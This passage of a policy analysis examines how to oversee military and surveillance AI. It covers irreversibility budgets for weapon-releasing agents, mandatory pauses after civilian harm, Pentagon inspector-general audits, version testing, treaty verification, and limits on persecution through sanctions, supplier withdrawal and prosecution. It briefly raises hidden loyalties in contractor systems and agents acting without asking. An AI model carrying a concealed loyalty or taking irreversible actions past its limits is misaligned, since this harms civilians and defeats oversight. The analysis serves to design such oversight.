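The single number is the least convincing part of the proposal. An army could leave it out and still use the irreversibility budget, the mandatory review and, above all, the principle that software outside the agent enforces the restrictions. The budget needs to be set carefully for weapons, because if each release uses 1 point of a 5-point budget, an agent could release weapons five times before it had to stop and ask.

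### A mandatory pause after grave harm

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) wants Congress to require three things after credible evidence of grave civilian harm: a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public account of the system's role. He compares this to the way some software companies stop releasing new features once failures exceed an agreed level.

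The scope of a suspension depends on which missions count as comparable. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to Hudson, so suspending it everywhere would have halted the campaign or sent staff back to older methods, which might have been no safer. A narrower pause after Minab could have covered only buildings whose records nobody had confirmed within a year. It could have started in early March, after the preliminary internal review.

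If one strike in 1,000 led to a three-day pause, 13,500 strikes would result in about 40 days of pauses, assuming none overlapped. Commanders would object that an enemy could fake a massacre to gain a pause. Keeping the first pause short, and extending it only if the evidence holds up, would reduce that risk.

The rule also gives a military a reason not to look for evidence, because a military that stops tracking civilian deaths will rarely have to pause. Findings from outside bodies such as the UN or Airwars would therefore have to count under the rule.

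Hudson notes that a House committee's draft of the defence bill would extend Pentagon AI policy to software that influences target selection, but would not require a pause. The House narrowly passed its bill in July 2026, and Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version that month to protest against the Iran war, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

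### Inspections that have taken place

The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), has audited the programme for reducing civilian harm, but not the targeting software. The programme had 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions. By February 2025, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four, and a database for tracking civilian harm was due to begin operating that October. Staff cuts followed, offices stopped paying for the database, and the steering committee stopped meeting. By the end of September 2025, the Pentagon had not fully met any of the objectives.

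The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might be violating a policy that federal law requires it to have, and recommended a plan to comply. The under secretary for policy replied that no such plan was needed, and the inspector general had no power to require one.

The Intercept (2026) reports that a former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre called even this report a "whitewash". On the day the report came out, the US commander overseeing the Iran war said he had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, which the database could have been used to do. Just Security reports doubts about the watchdog's independence, because the administration dismissed the previous inspector general and his successor had ties to the administration. However, the evaluation began before Trump took office, and many of its findings match earlier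 research by a civilian-protection group.

More inspections may follow. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of how US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, selects and strikes targets. The Institute for Law & AI reports that last year's defence act requires the DoD to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses.

Outsiders have also inspected systems without permission. Cure53 examined the Xinjiang police app and Ukrainian analysts examined recovered V2U drones, but neither could see the orders or the central software behind these systems.

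### Secrecy, updates and other states' code

Armies have good reasons to keep thresholds secret, because an enemy who knew which habits raise a score could avoid them. This is a reason to restrict who inspects a system and what they publish. Inspectors with security clearances could see everything and publish only totals, such as the number of threshold changes and the share of errors in a sample. Sahoo suggests keeping technical details classified while telling civilian overseers about each incident, who was responsible and what changed. Inspection also needs to be hard to bypass. The Biden administration's guidance on national security AI called for independent evaluation but gave agencies sweeping discretion to waive it, according to Tech Policy Press.

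An inspection goes out of date when the system is updated. If a supplier releases a new version every month, repeating the 299-case test takes about 1,800 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. That is a small workload, but the test would only catch common errors. To rule out an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 clean results for each version. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who spoke at the September hearing, pointed out that a statistical system can produce a very different output after a small change in the input. Passing one case is therefore weak evidence that the system will pass a similar one. He also warned that a complex system's recommendations are hard to reconstruct afterwards, so logs should keep the exact input and software version.

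Testers can run a system without seeing its code, so trade secrets are only a limited obstacle. Testers need deeper access only to look for problems that tests would probably miss, such as a hidden loyalty. A ministry could make that access a condition of payment. It has reason to insist because US military contractors, as Crootof notes, are protected from product liability and have every incentive to overstate what their products can do.

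Checking another state's software is much harder. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government could show them one program and load another the next day. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, can prove that a particular machine holds the program inspectors approved, but not that every other machine does. Sahoo hopes that states will share standard control scores to verify treaties, but each state would calculate its own scores. A treaty could more realistically limit behavior that other states can observe, such as where and for how long a weapon flies, and require states to keep logs for investigators to examine after an incident.

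### When the goal is persecution

Almost all of these controls fail if the people in charge want to persecute someone. If the police in Xinjiang wrote an honest specification, signed every threshold, checked their records each week and spent an hour reviewing each name, they would detain worshippers more reliably. A drone that followed every order to track worshippers could score a perfect 1 on Sahoo's scale. Officials would never begin a pause for grave harm, because they would count the detentions as successes.

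Any remaining checks have to come from people the persecutors do not control. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Xinjiang's police and to eight Chinese technology companies, including the camera maker Hikvision, over the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities. The restrictions made American components harder to get, but the surveillance platform was already running, and a Chinese state contractor had supplied it.

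A supplier can also withdraw its service, which works best when no competitor will take over the work. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry in response to an investigation by The Guardian and its partners, which reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian reported that the unit had by then moved the data and planned to use Amazon instead.

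Sanctions can target officials personally. In July 2020 the US Treasury froze any American assets of Xinjiang's police bureau and the region's Communist Party secretary, Chen Quanguo, and described the data platform when explaining its decision. Chen kept his post for another 17 months.

Without leaks, outsiders would know little about whom such systems select. The bulletins in the China Cables showed how many flagged people officials detained in one week. Asiye Abdulaheb, a Uyghur living in the Netherlands, said in 2019 that she had helped release the documents and had received death threats.

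Prosecution is the slowest of these measures. The French company Amesys sold internet surveillance equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. Human rights groups filed a complaint in 2011, and ten years later French judges charged the company's former head with complicity in torture. Prosecutors in such a case must show what the seller knew about the equipment's use. A written specification or signed threshold could become evidence even if it protected nobody at the time, so a persecuting government has a reason not to write one.
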